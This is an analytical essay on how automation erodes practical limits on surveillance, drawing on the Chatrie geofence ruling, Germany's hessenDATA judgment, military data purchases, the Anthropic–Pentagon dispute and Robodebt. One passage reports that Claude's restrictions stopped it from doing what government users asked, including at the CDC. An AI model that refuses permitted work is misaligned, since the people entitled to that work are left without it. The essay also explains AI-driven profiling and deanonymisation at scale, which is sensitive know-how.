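The police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to reveal which phones were inside a boundary at a certain time. The boundary was a circle of 150 metres around the credit union. Google held the data because its Location History feature recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres. Google first gave the police an hour of data, without names, on 19 users who had been inside the circle. It then supplied two hours of movements for nine of them, including movements outside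 the circle, and finally named three people. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential district straight after it.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices concluded that the police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the main opinion, which four others joined. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have treated the location records as Chatrie's property, like a diary left with someone else. That approach would protect the records regardless of what it cost to read them.

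Kagan's opinion depends heavily on how much effort surveillance takes. She wrote that Location History lets the police reconstruct people's movements in any area after the event and with "no real effort". In the past, officers usually couldn't record every movement of a single car, let alone those of any number of people in any number of places.

The government replied that two hours of movements reveal very little. Kagan answered that two hours are enough to show a visit to a psychiatrist, a defence lawyer or a political rally. Some of the data in this case showed trips to private homes, a school and a hospital. More fundamentally, she rejected the idea that constitutional protection begins only once an intrusion "goes too far". The police had picked their two hours from a database that held nearly everything, and she thought the danger was their access to the whole database.

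Demand for this data had grown quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020. If each of those 11,000 had exposed 19 phones, as the first step did in Midlothian, they would have exposed about 209,000 phones, nearly all belonging to people who had nothing to do with the crimes.

These requests were all warrants, even though the government maintained that the police didn't need one. Their number grew elevenfold in two years while judges were approving each one. Requiring a warrant may stop unjustified searches, but it evidently didn't keep the volume down. Google did reduce the volume in July 2025 by moving Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants.

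Other companies still collect locations. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose app may record where its customers are. The ruling would normally require a warrant for that data too. Agencies can still try to buy such data, so a lawyer quoted in CyberScoop's *Supreme Court delivers ‘major win’ for tech privacy in Chatrie ruling* (2026) wants Congress to require a warrant for purchases.

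The Court left the court of appeals to decide whether the search was lawful. That court has to consider whether the warrant was specific enough, and whether the police had good enough grounds, at each of the three steps. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would already have ruled against the second and third steps, because the warrant let officers choose whom to examine more closely. The officers first asked for further data on all 19 users, and shortened the list only because Google insisted. According to NC Criminal Law, it is still unclear whether any geofence warrant can be valid.

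### What the dissenters argued

Alito wrote the main dissent, though the majority had quoted his words from Jones. He first argued that the Court should not have taken the case, because Google had already abandoned the system and the evidence would almost certainly remain admissible, since the police had relied in good faith on a judge's warrant. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only this part of the dissent.

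On the main question, Alito accepted, as he had in Jones, that following someone for weeks was different from following them briefly. But the police had obtained only two hours of data here, and the circle was centred on a public place. Chatrie had also chosen to switch on Location History. Most Google account holders hadn't, and their phones worked without it, whereas nobody can use a phone without connecting to a mast. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with these arguments while accepting the Carpenter decision.

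The dissenters have a good case if one compares two hours of data with two hours of tailing, since an officer could have followed Chatrie along public streets without a warrant. Gorsuch asked why doing the same thing digitally should be any different. One answer is that the police had no suspect to follow. To get the same information on foot, officers would have had to surround the credit union before the robbery and follow everyone who came near it, and do the same at every other place where somebody might commit a crime. Without the geofence, the police would realistically have had no such record.

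Alito's comparison with bank records is harder to answer. Card payments can show which causes people support and which doctors they visit, and living without a card is nearly as difficult as living without a phone. Yet the police don't need a warrant for bank records under the third-party doctrine. That rule dates from 1976, when an investigator had to go through cheques and deposit slips by hand. If the difficulty of surveillance matters for location data, it ought to matter for a program that reads every customer's payments, but the Court hasn't said so.

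In a passage that no other justice joined, Alito complained that all that now mattered was whether the police could easily get location information with technology that didn't exist in an earlier age. He predicted that the warrant requirement would spread to every kind of digital surveillance. He also thought that legislatures, not courts, should be mainly responsible for regulating new methods of investigation.

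### Police data that nobody had connected

The American cases concern how the police obtain information, while a German case concerned what they may do with information they already hold, which is closer to the insurer's situation. In 2017, the state of Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham software and ran it under the name hessenDATA. It linked records of offences, case files, phone data and the contents of seized phones, which had been kept in separate systems. About 2,100 people had access to it, and the police used it in around 14,000 cases a year. Hamburg passed a law nearly identical to Hesse's but had not yet used it.

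Hesse bought the software because the investigation into a series of murders that the NSU, a neo-Nazi group, had committed across Germany revealed how badly information flowed between police systems. The state argued that without automated analysis, signs of planned crimes would go unnoticed in its own records. Here too, the alternative to the software is no analysis at all, since the claimed benefit is warnings that nobody would otherwise have found.

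In *Automated data analysis* (16 February 2023), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that purpose as legitimate. But it held that automated analysis is a separate intrusion from the original collection for everyone whose data the police process.

Until then, German law had relied mainly on purpose limitation. Under this principle, the police may reuse data for the task for which they collected it, and for another task only if that task is comparably important. The judges noted that the principle dated from a time when people did most of the work of reviewing and linking data, so what the police could find out depended on "the practical limits on the amount of work that could be done". The new software was meant to overcome those limits, so purpose limitation might no longer be enough.

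The more serious the intrusion, the more the law must require. To assess seriousness, the judges looked mainly at which data the police may use and which methods they may apply to it. An analysis is more intrusive if it includes witnesses and victims as well as suspects, or if it searches for statistical oddities without starting from a known fact. It is more intrusive still if it scores how dangerous individual people are or uses self-learning systems whose results nobody can check. The error rate is only one of many considerations. The intrusion is smaller if the software checks someone's data in seconds, finds no match and nothing further happens.

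If the software can build detailed profiles or draw innocent people into an investigation, the police may use it only to protect something as important as life, liberty or the security of the state. They also need specific facts that point to an emerging danger (an "identifiable danger" in the judgment). For less serious intrusions, the law can relax one of these conditions. Purpose limitation alone may be enough if the software reveals no more about people than the police "could realistically" have learned without it, "albeit more slowly and laboriously".

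This last test resembles a human baseline, but the word "realistically" excludes work that is possible only in principle. A team of detectives could read every police file in Hesse, but no state would pay for that. The test still compares the results of one analysis with the results of one investigation. If each of hessenDATA's 14,000 yearly cases would have taken a clerk a week, every case might pass, even though the police would have needed about 300 extra clerks. The judges deal with volume elsewhere, by treating an intrusion as more serious when it affects more people.

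*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on its judgment, explains that both states' provisions on preventing crime were unconstitutional because they allowed the police to analyse unlimited amounts of data by almost any method. The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately but let Hesse keep using its own under strict conditions until 30 September 2023 at the latest. The provisions on averting a danger remained in force because the court had no admissible complaint against them.

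Hesse's police had said their practice was narrower than the law allowed, and software for unlimited analysis did not yet exist. The judges still ruled against the law because they assessed what it permitted. An evaluation of hessenDATA as it worked in 2022 would not have covered anything the police added later, whereas a statute can rule out such additions in advance.

### After the German judgment

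Other German governments took the judgment as permission to go ahead, subject to restrictions. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister announced that he would create a legal basis for the state's own system, VeRA (*Herrmann*, Euro Security, 2023). By September 2026, the federal and state parliaments had produced widely varying rules, and constitutional complaints were pending against two of them, according to *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026). Police in several states were already using automated analysis, and draft laws would extend it to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police.

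Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, point out that legislators have made little use of the court's detailed guidance on how to make such analysis less intrusive, above all by limiting which data goes into it. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that nothing in the federal drafts would stop officers who are looking for one small piece of information from searching all the available data.

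In *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, Botta (2026) goes further and argues that the harm begins before anyone runs a search. To prepare for analysis, the police merge data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool. Botta considers the lack of limits on how long the data stays there enough to make the laws unconstitutional. If the pool itself is the intrusion, the number and accuracy of searches would not fully measure it.

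### Uses that the EU bans outright

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. One ban covers AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet or security cameras. Another covers systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits. The Act also bans certain kinds of social scoring and, with some exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places.

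Each of these bans applies even if the system outperforms a human. A face database built by indiscriminate scraping is illegal even if it never misidentifies anyone. The Act's preamble justifies this ban partly on the ground that such scraping adds to the feeling of mass surveillance. That harm comes from the scale of the collection and would remain if every match were correct.

The bans are narrow, however. A program may still help an officer assess a suspect if verifiable facts already link the suspect to a crime. The ban on live facial recognition does not extend to searching recorded footage for a face. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, classes police analysis tools as generally "high-risk", a category that the Act regulates but permits. None of these bans would clearly cover an agent that identifies forum users from their posts, or an insurer that searches its old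 phone calls for inconsistencies.

### How much is too much

If the difficulty of surveillance counts as a protection, every tool that makes the police more efficient becomes suspect. The Supreme Court raised this objection in the 1983 beeper case, when it declined to equate police efficiency with unconstitutionality. A fingerprint database finds in seconds a match that might have taken an examiner with a card index months. It saves far more than nine-tenths of the time, yet hardly anyone thinks the police should need a warrant for each comparison. The difficulty of surveillance also protected the Midlothian robber, whom the police had failed to identify in three weeks of ordinary investigation.

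Bankston and Soltani reply that greater efficiency is desirable, but that sudden and very large increases in police power need new legal limits. They rely on the law professor Orin Kerr's theory that courts keep a balance by tightening the rules when technology helps the police and loosening them when it helps criminals. Such limits can still let the police use the technology. After the Chatrie ruling, the police can ask a judge for location data, and in an emergency they can seek it without a judge's approval. The German judgment lets police search their files when they have specific facts about a threat to someone's life.

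The fingerprint example shows that cost alone is a poor test. A fingerprint match shows that a certain person touched a certain object, while a month of location data can reveal someone's religion, illnesses and love affairs. The German test works better here than the tenfold rule because it covers what the police learn as well as how easily they learn it. Bankston and Soltani themselves say that cost shouldn't be the only factor.

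The difficulty of surveillance can also matter for a reason besides privacy. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, argue that bureaucratic friction checks the state's power and that software like Palantir's can remove it. For example, an officer who has to request a file from another department must give a reason, and a colleague may refuse. If the officer can open the file with a click, nobody else needs to hear the reason. The German judges deliberately restore some of that friction by requiring a written justification for each preventive analysis.

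Nobody has found a good way to decide how much surveillance is too much. Kagan avoided choosing a number of hours by protecting all phone location data and pointed out that the police could get around a six-hour limit by making two requests. But under her approach, courts will still have to decide whether card payments and search histories get the same protection. The German judges left most of these choices to parliaments, which have so far been reluctant to make them.

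*Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes capping the number of searches and seizures police may carry out in a given period. It is the only one of these proposals that limits volume directly. If Virginia's police could use only 50 geofence warrants a year, they would have to save them for serious crimes, much as they once had to save their surveillance teams. Lawmakers would still have to decide what counts as one search. The Midlothian warrant could count as one search of a company's database, as 19 searches of people's phones, or as several hundred million searches, one for each person whose records Google's software had to check.

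## The dispute over US military analysis of bought personal data

A warrant requirement limits what a US agency can demand from a company, but the agency can also buy personal data from data brokers, as anyone can. This data is called commercially available information. Brokers gather records from apps, websites, credit bureaus and public registers, and sell them as profiles of individuals. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which could include analysing such data. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in response, and Anthropic sued.

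### How the military buys location and browsing data

Much of the data comes from ordinary phone apps. A broker called X-Mode paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a weather app and popular dating and Muslim prayer apps. The code sent users' locations to X-Mode, which sold them to military customers. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology describe this example in a court filing, *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). US Special Operations Command bought access to another product, Locate X, which lets an analyst draw a shape on a map, see which tracked phones were inside it and follow any of them elsewhere. Police in Midlothian went to a judge before doing much the same with Google's data.

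By January 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency had been buying location data from American phones for two and a half years. It kept the data in a separate database that staff could search with internal approval. Five military bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), have bought internet traffic records that can show which websites a person visits. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes one such database as growing by more than 100 billion records a day. The Pentagon admits that it buys data but has not disclosed how much. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said that if spies had collected the same information by traditional methods, it would be top secret and kept in a safe.

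### Why the government considers the purchases lawful

American privacy law mostly regulates how the government forces others to hand over data. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant, court order or subpoena for certain records held by communications and computing companies, but doesn't cover data brokers. The Pentagon maintains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act doesn't cover purchases either. The Pentagon's 2016 manual classes anything the public can buy as "publicly available", and lets staff deliberately collect such information about Americans if they reasonably believe a department function requires it.

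The remaining possible legal limit is the Fourth Amendment. In Carpenter and Chatrie, the Supreme Court protected location records that police had compelled companies to produce, and agencies argue that a purchase compels nobody. In 2022, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, listed further arguments, including that the seller can consent to the sale and that intelligence work may have special needs that exempt it from the usual rule.

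Unlike an advertiser, the government can put people on a watchlist, which is a reason to forbid the army to buy a list that any advertiser can buy, even if such a ban seems odd. The same 2022 report acknowledged that commercial data increases the government's power and that people could misuse it to pry into private lives. It also noted that smartphones have in effect made billions of people carry tracking devices, which nobody would have let the government require.

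### What language models add

Agencies were combining these records long before language models. Older systems link records that share an identifier, such as a name or telephone number. ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, has used one such system, Palantir's FALCON-SA, to find connections between people across government and commercial databases. The combined records can reveal a "pattern of life", meaning someone's routines, contacts and regular journeys. But analysts first had to sort the information into categories, and the systems could not match a forum post with no name or number to other records.

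A language model can infer political views that the writer of the post never states. Lermen and colleagues showed that it can sometimes also identify the writer. An analyst can also ask for everyone with a given characteristic. Just Security's examples are asking who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views or who is likely to organise an anti-abortion rally. Answering such a question about a million people once required someone to read what they had all written.

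In Nazzaro's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists says, much as Schneier does, that the limit on surveillance used to be collecting data and is now analysing it.

The AI's answers may be wrong, and analysts may have reason to act on them anyway. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. An analyst may also expect more blame for ignoring a correct flag than for acting on a false one. If the search covers people nobody suspects, most flags could be wrong, as with the fraud agency's unselected files.

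### From a contract clause to a blacklisting

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

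That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. (The administration now calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

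Amodei refused publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported lawful foreign intelligence work but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. His example was bought records of people's movements, browsing and associations, which AI could assemble into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". He also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

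The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defence. He formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. One day later, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying the label, emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and said "we are very close here".

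OpenAI had reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

### Two labels and two rulings

Hegseth had issued two labels, one under a 2010 law that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from its national security systems and the other under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. As Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, a company excluded under the 2018 act can challenge the exclusion in the federal appeals court in Washington, the DC Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in California.

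On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the label under the older law and the wider bans were unlawful. The older law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and noted that the company can't alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

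On 25 September, the DC Circuit voted two to one to uphold the label under the 2018 act. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin discusses one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals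 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different labels. The 2018 act still lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its information systems, including where a contractor would have installed it. Lin's ruling covers the older label, as well as the ban across other agencies and the order that contractors cut all ties. The reasoning is much harder to reconcile, because Lin saw the events as retaliation for speech, while the DC Circuit majority saw them as a disagreement over a contract. But the DC Circuit's decisions don't bind federal courts in California, so its ruling doesn't overturn hers.

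On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the DC Circuit to rehear the case, partly because of this conflict. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. On 20 November, Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to a rehearing.

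The cases concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses to help, and neither court decided whether the military may use AI to profile Americans from bought data. Guariglia (2026) notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that, even on the treatment of suppliers, Lin left open whether a company's choice of permitted uses is protected speech.

### Lawful now or feasible before

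Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that the contract needed no further restriction because the law and the department's own policies already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. If he was right, Anthropic's clause banned only what was already illegal, while giving a private company a say in what the clause meant. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials could phone to ask for an exception to one of the limits. A general would understandably object to that. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military's powers, but they have no such control over a software company. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security says in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* that it is "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control of its capabilities within the law.

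Anthropic replied that mass surveillance with AI is legal only because the law hasn't caught up. When Congress wrote the privacy statutes, nobody could compile a file on every resident from scattered purchases of data, so Congress had no reason to forbid the military to do it. Now that it can be done, complying with those statutes does little to protect people.

The Pentagon and Anthropic judge the same use of AI against different baselines. The Pentagon compares it with what is already lawful. In its view, if an analyst may read one person's bought records, a model may read everyone's, so AI adds no power that needs a new rule. Anthropic compares it with what was feasible before AI, when most people's records were not analyzed at all, and so sees AI as adding almost the entire capability.

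Current law is a poor baseline for judging harm that grows with the number of people profiled, because if it permits profiling one US resident, it permits profiling all 340 million or so. Germany's constitutional judges avoided this problem by treating automated analysis as a separate intrusion, even when the police already held the data.

Anthropic's argument is a good reason for a new limit, but less clearly a reason to put that limit in a supplier's contract. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that in a democracy neither the Pentagon nor a company should be making these rules. Amodei has also said that making them is Congress's job. The clause was also a weak safeguard because it depended on the Pentagon to keep its word. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

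### What the Army managed with 1,500 agents

During the Vietnam War, a US Army domestic surveillance programme called CONUS Intel used human agents to monitor and infiltrate civil rights organisations, anti-war demonstrations and women's liberation groups. According to Just Security, it had about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. That is about 67 files per agent and roughly one for every 2,000 people in the country at the time.

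The Army would need about 5 million agents to keep files on all of today's residents at the same rate, roughly four times as many people as now serve on active duty. The number of agents required limited how many people the Army could keep files on, even without a law.

Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each attempt to identify a forum user. As an illustration, the same price per profile would give these totals:

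| Number of profiles | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $4 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (the Army's files) | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| 340 million (all US residents) | $340 million | $1.36 billion |

Anthropic's $200 million agreement would have paid for 50 to 200 million profiles at these prices.

The totals are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the price comes from a different task. The agent in that experiment searched the web for the names of people whose posts made them unusually easy to identify. A military system might start with location trails and browsing logs, which could take much more or much less computing to analyse. The price also excludes buying and storing the data and checking the results. The Army's agents also went to meetings and joined organisations, where they could learn things that data brokers don't sell.

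Even if a profile actually cost ten times as much, 100,000 of them would cost at most $4 million. That is about ten days' pay for 1,500 agents, assuming each earns $100,000 a year.

Most of the people a model could profile would never have had an Army file. Comparing the model's profiles one by one with the Army agents' files would therefore miss the increase in the number of people profiled, as would the imagined comparison with investigators.

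### What counts as surveillance

Civil liberties groups think both sides leave the main question unanswered. Just Security argues that being told mass domestic surveillance is illegal is reassuring only if one knows what the term covers. The Pentagon doesn't count its purchases of data, and the government doesn't count foreign intelligence programmes that sweep up Americans' messages without a warrant. With those exclusions, officials could truthfully deny conducting mass domestic surveillance while holding detailed records on most of the population.

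The ACLU and CDT filing gives examples of agencies stretching such terms. A law once let the government demand business records that were "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations, and the NSA used it for years to collect records of nearly every American phone call. Other rules restrict the "intentional" collection of Americans' information. Agencies that buy a worldwide dataset can say they want the data on foreigners and collected the data on Americans unintentionally. They often then keep and search the Americans' data.

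Government lawyers may also decide in secret what is lawful. After the September 11 attacks, they approved the NSA's warrantless wiretapping in memos that the public saw only years later. People who suspect an agency is watching them have trouble challenging the surveillance, because they usually can't prove it and the government can invoke state secrets. For these reasons, the groups consider "all lawful uses" a very weak limit.

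Axios reported that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon didn't explicitly prohibit analysing bought data. After a backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amended terms under which its systems must not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. If the Pentagon read "intentionally" as agencies have read it elsewhere, this term would exclude little. Another new term barred the department's intelligence agencies from using OpenAI's services. That term is easier to check than the first, and more useful because the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency are both known to buy personal data.

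Anthropic's clause has a similar gap. The ACLU and CDT cite reports that the company did not object to the use of Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' messages.

The executive branch's 2024 framework for commercially available information promises extra protection for "sensitive" data but leaves each agency to decide what counts as sensitive. It doesn't list even location data. Agencies must judge, for example, whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information. On 5 June 2026, Trump rescinded the Biden administration's rules for AI in national security. The replacement requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law but doesn't specify how. As of July, a framework with the details was due in September 2026.

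### Whether the Pentagon planned any of this

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Nazzaro that, given the restrictions in US law, it "seems unlikely" that mass surveillance was ever the Pentagon's aim. Michael called the suggestion crazy and said that the Pentagon was not the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, attributed the dispute more to "personalities and politics" than to real policy differences.

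No public evidence contradicts their account, and the negotiations fit it fairly well. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. A government can object to a supplier veto even if it has no wish to do what the clause forbids. But if they are right, accepting the clause would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. Amodei said that, as far as the company knew, the two limits had not hindered the military's use of Claude.

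Just Security is less reassured because the Army has spied on political movements before. In 2025, Trump sent more than 8,000 troops to six American cities to police protests, and a presidential memorandum that year directed investigations of domestic groups and their funders. Guariglia, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, advised looking at what the government is building now because the uses tend to come later. Once the models and the data are on the same networks, a later administration could revive the Army's spying programme without having to recruit 1,500 agents.

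### People outside the United States

Privacy International's *The Anthropic and US Government conflict is larger than you think* (2026) objects that the argument is about AI surveillance "but only of Americans". Amodei's statement does endorse foreign intelligence work in the sentence before it condemns the domestic kind. But before AI, compiling a profile of everyone in Indonesia or Brazil was just as impractical, so AI removes the same practical protection there.

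The military's purchases also cover people outside the United States. Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so counting only harm to Americans leaves out nearly everyone a military could profile.

Governments have long treated foreigners differently from their own citizens, and a military that couldn't spy abroad would be of limited use. That may justify watching a foreign army or a suspected terrorist, but it's a much weaker reason to analyse the movements of everybody who uses a prayer app. People in other countries can't necessarily rely on their own governments for protection either. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, finds that Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many of the rules that might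 otherwise govern their use of AI.

### Bills before Congress

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate didn't take it up. Similar bills, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act, were pending as of July 2026.

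Another proposal, in a defence bill, would prohibit the government from labelling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). This would make it safer for a company to refuse surveillance work, but the Pentagon could still give the work to a company that accepts.

A ban on purchases would do more for the people in the data, because it would remove much of the material for profiles, whoever supplied the AI. But it would not limit how many people agencies profile with data they already have. Agencies also get data from each other without buying it. Nazzaro reports that ICE has been receiving taxpayer records from the Internal Revenue Service, Medicaid data from the health department and passenger information from the Transportation Security Administration.

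## Australia's automated welfare debts

Agencies can use shared data to demand money as well as to watch people. Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's government used tax office records to claim at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients, in a programme that became known as Robodebt. The government had no proper legal basis for these debts. Justice Beach of the Federal Court, who gives these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), called the programme "a fiasco in public administration".

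Robodebt matched two sets of records and did some division, which a spreadsheet could have done. It didn't use machine learning, but it matters here because the government automated a check that staff had carried out on a small share of cases and tried to apply it to nearly all of them. The results are also unusually well documented. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and obtained over 958,000 government documents, according to the text in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

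### How the debts arose

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, because the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers report each worker's pay to the tax office, but they may give only a total for the whole financial year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, compared this total with what the person had reported. If the two didn't match, it wrote to the person and asked them to explain the difference online.

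Some people explained the difference to the department's satisfaction. If a person didn't reply, or agreed that the employer's total was correct, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. It then calculated the benefit the person should have received on that average income. If the actual payments had been higher, the department treated the excess as a debt and could add a 10% penalty. It collected the money from current benefits and tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

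This example uses invented numbers and simplified benefit rules. A fruit picker works for ten fortnights of the year, earns $1,300 in each and claims no benefit. For the other 16 fortnights, the picker has no work, correctly reports earning nothing and receives $500 a fortnight in benefits. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar a recipient earns above $100 a fortnight. The employer reports $13,000 for the year, which averages $500 a fortnight.

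| | What happened | What averaging implied |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each of the 10 working fortnights | $1,300 | $500 |
| Earnings in each of the 16 other fortnights | $0 | $500 |
| Correct benefit in each of those 16 fortnights | $500 | $300 |
| Overpayment for the year | $0 | $3,200 |

With the penalty, the picker owes $3,520. Logging on doesn't necessarily help, because the picker may recognise the $13,000 figure as correct and confirm it. The commission found that people did this without any warning that the department would use their answer to raise a debt.

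Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that the method also works badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. A student who lives on benefits until December and starts a full-time job in January can have no earnings for half the tax year and a full salary for the other half.

### The case for checking everyone

The department had more data matches than its staff could review. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reproduces an email from November 2014 in which an official explained that the tax data had produced matches for 260,000 people in the latest financial year. The department had enough staff to review about 30,000 of them, and chose those with the highest risk. A separate analysis counted 866,857 matches from the three previous years that nobody had examined.

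The royal commission puts the usual number of reviews lower, at about 20,000 a year. At that rate, clearing the backlog would have taken 43 years. For most of these records, the realistic alternative to automation was therefore no analysis at all. Officials expected the new checks to save $1.1 billion, and it was reasonable to want to recover public money that people weren't entitled to.

But the size of the backlog was a poor guide to how much people owed. The commission objected that a discrepancy doesn't necessarily mean an overpayment, and that staff had probably already found most of the money by reviewing the largest discrepancies. The invented fraud agency had the same problem when it moved from suspicious files to unselected ones.

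The department did test the plan on records from 2010–11, and 94% of the cases showed an overpayment when staff applied averaging. Because the test used averaging to identify overpayments, it would have counted the fruit picker as owing money, so the result is not strong support for the plan.

### From 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week

The department ran pilots in 2015 and a limited release to about 1,000 people in July 2016. In September 2016 it began sending 20,000 letters a week, contacting as many people each week as it had previously reviewed in a year.

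By 27 January 2017, the government had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Staff would have needed about five years to review that many files. Newspapers were already running many stories about demonstrably wrong debts, and some people had first heard of their debts from a debt collector.

The government kept relying on averaging alone for almost three more years. It stopped in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised that averaged tax data couldn't prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. In 2020 it announced refunds. According to the royal commission, the government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off a total of $1.751 billion in debts. The sums in the 2026 judgment are slightly higher.

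### An old method with fewer checks

Robodebt looked like a faster version of existing practice because welfare agencies already used averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission notes that they had done so for more than 30 years, but as a last resort, after experienced officers had examined the file, spoken to the recipient and asked employers for details. Averaging apparently overestimated people's earnings only occasionally, and there were few if any complaints. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) adds that officers usually had the recipient's agreement and other information suggesting that the average was about right.

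In 2014, staff designing the new programme discussed the risk of inaccurate debts with the department's lawyers. One of them later testified that the consensus was that this risk "already existed" and that internal reviews and appeals dealt with it effectively. This argument compares the risk in each case under the old and new processes but omits the number of cases. A safeguard that corrects a few hundred mistakes a year may not be able to correct tens of thousands.

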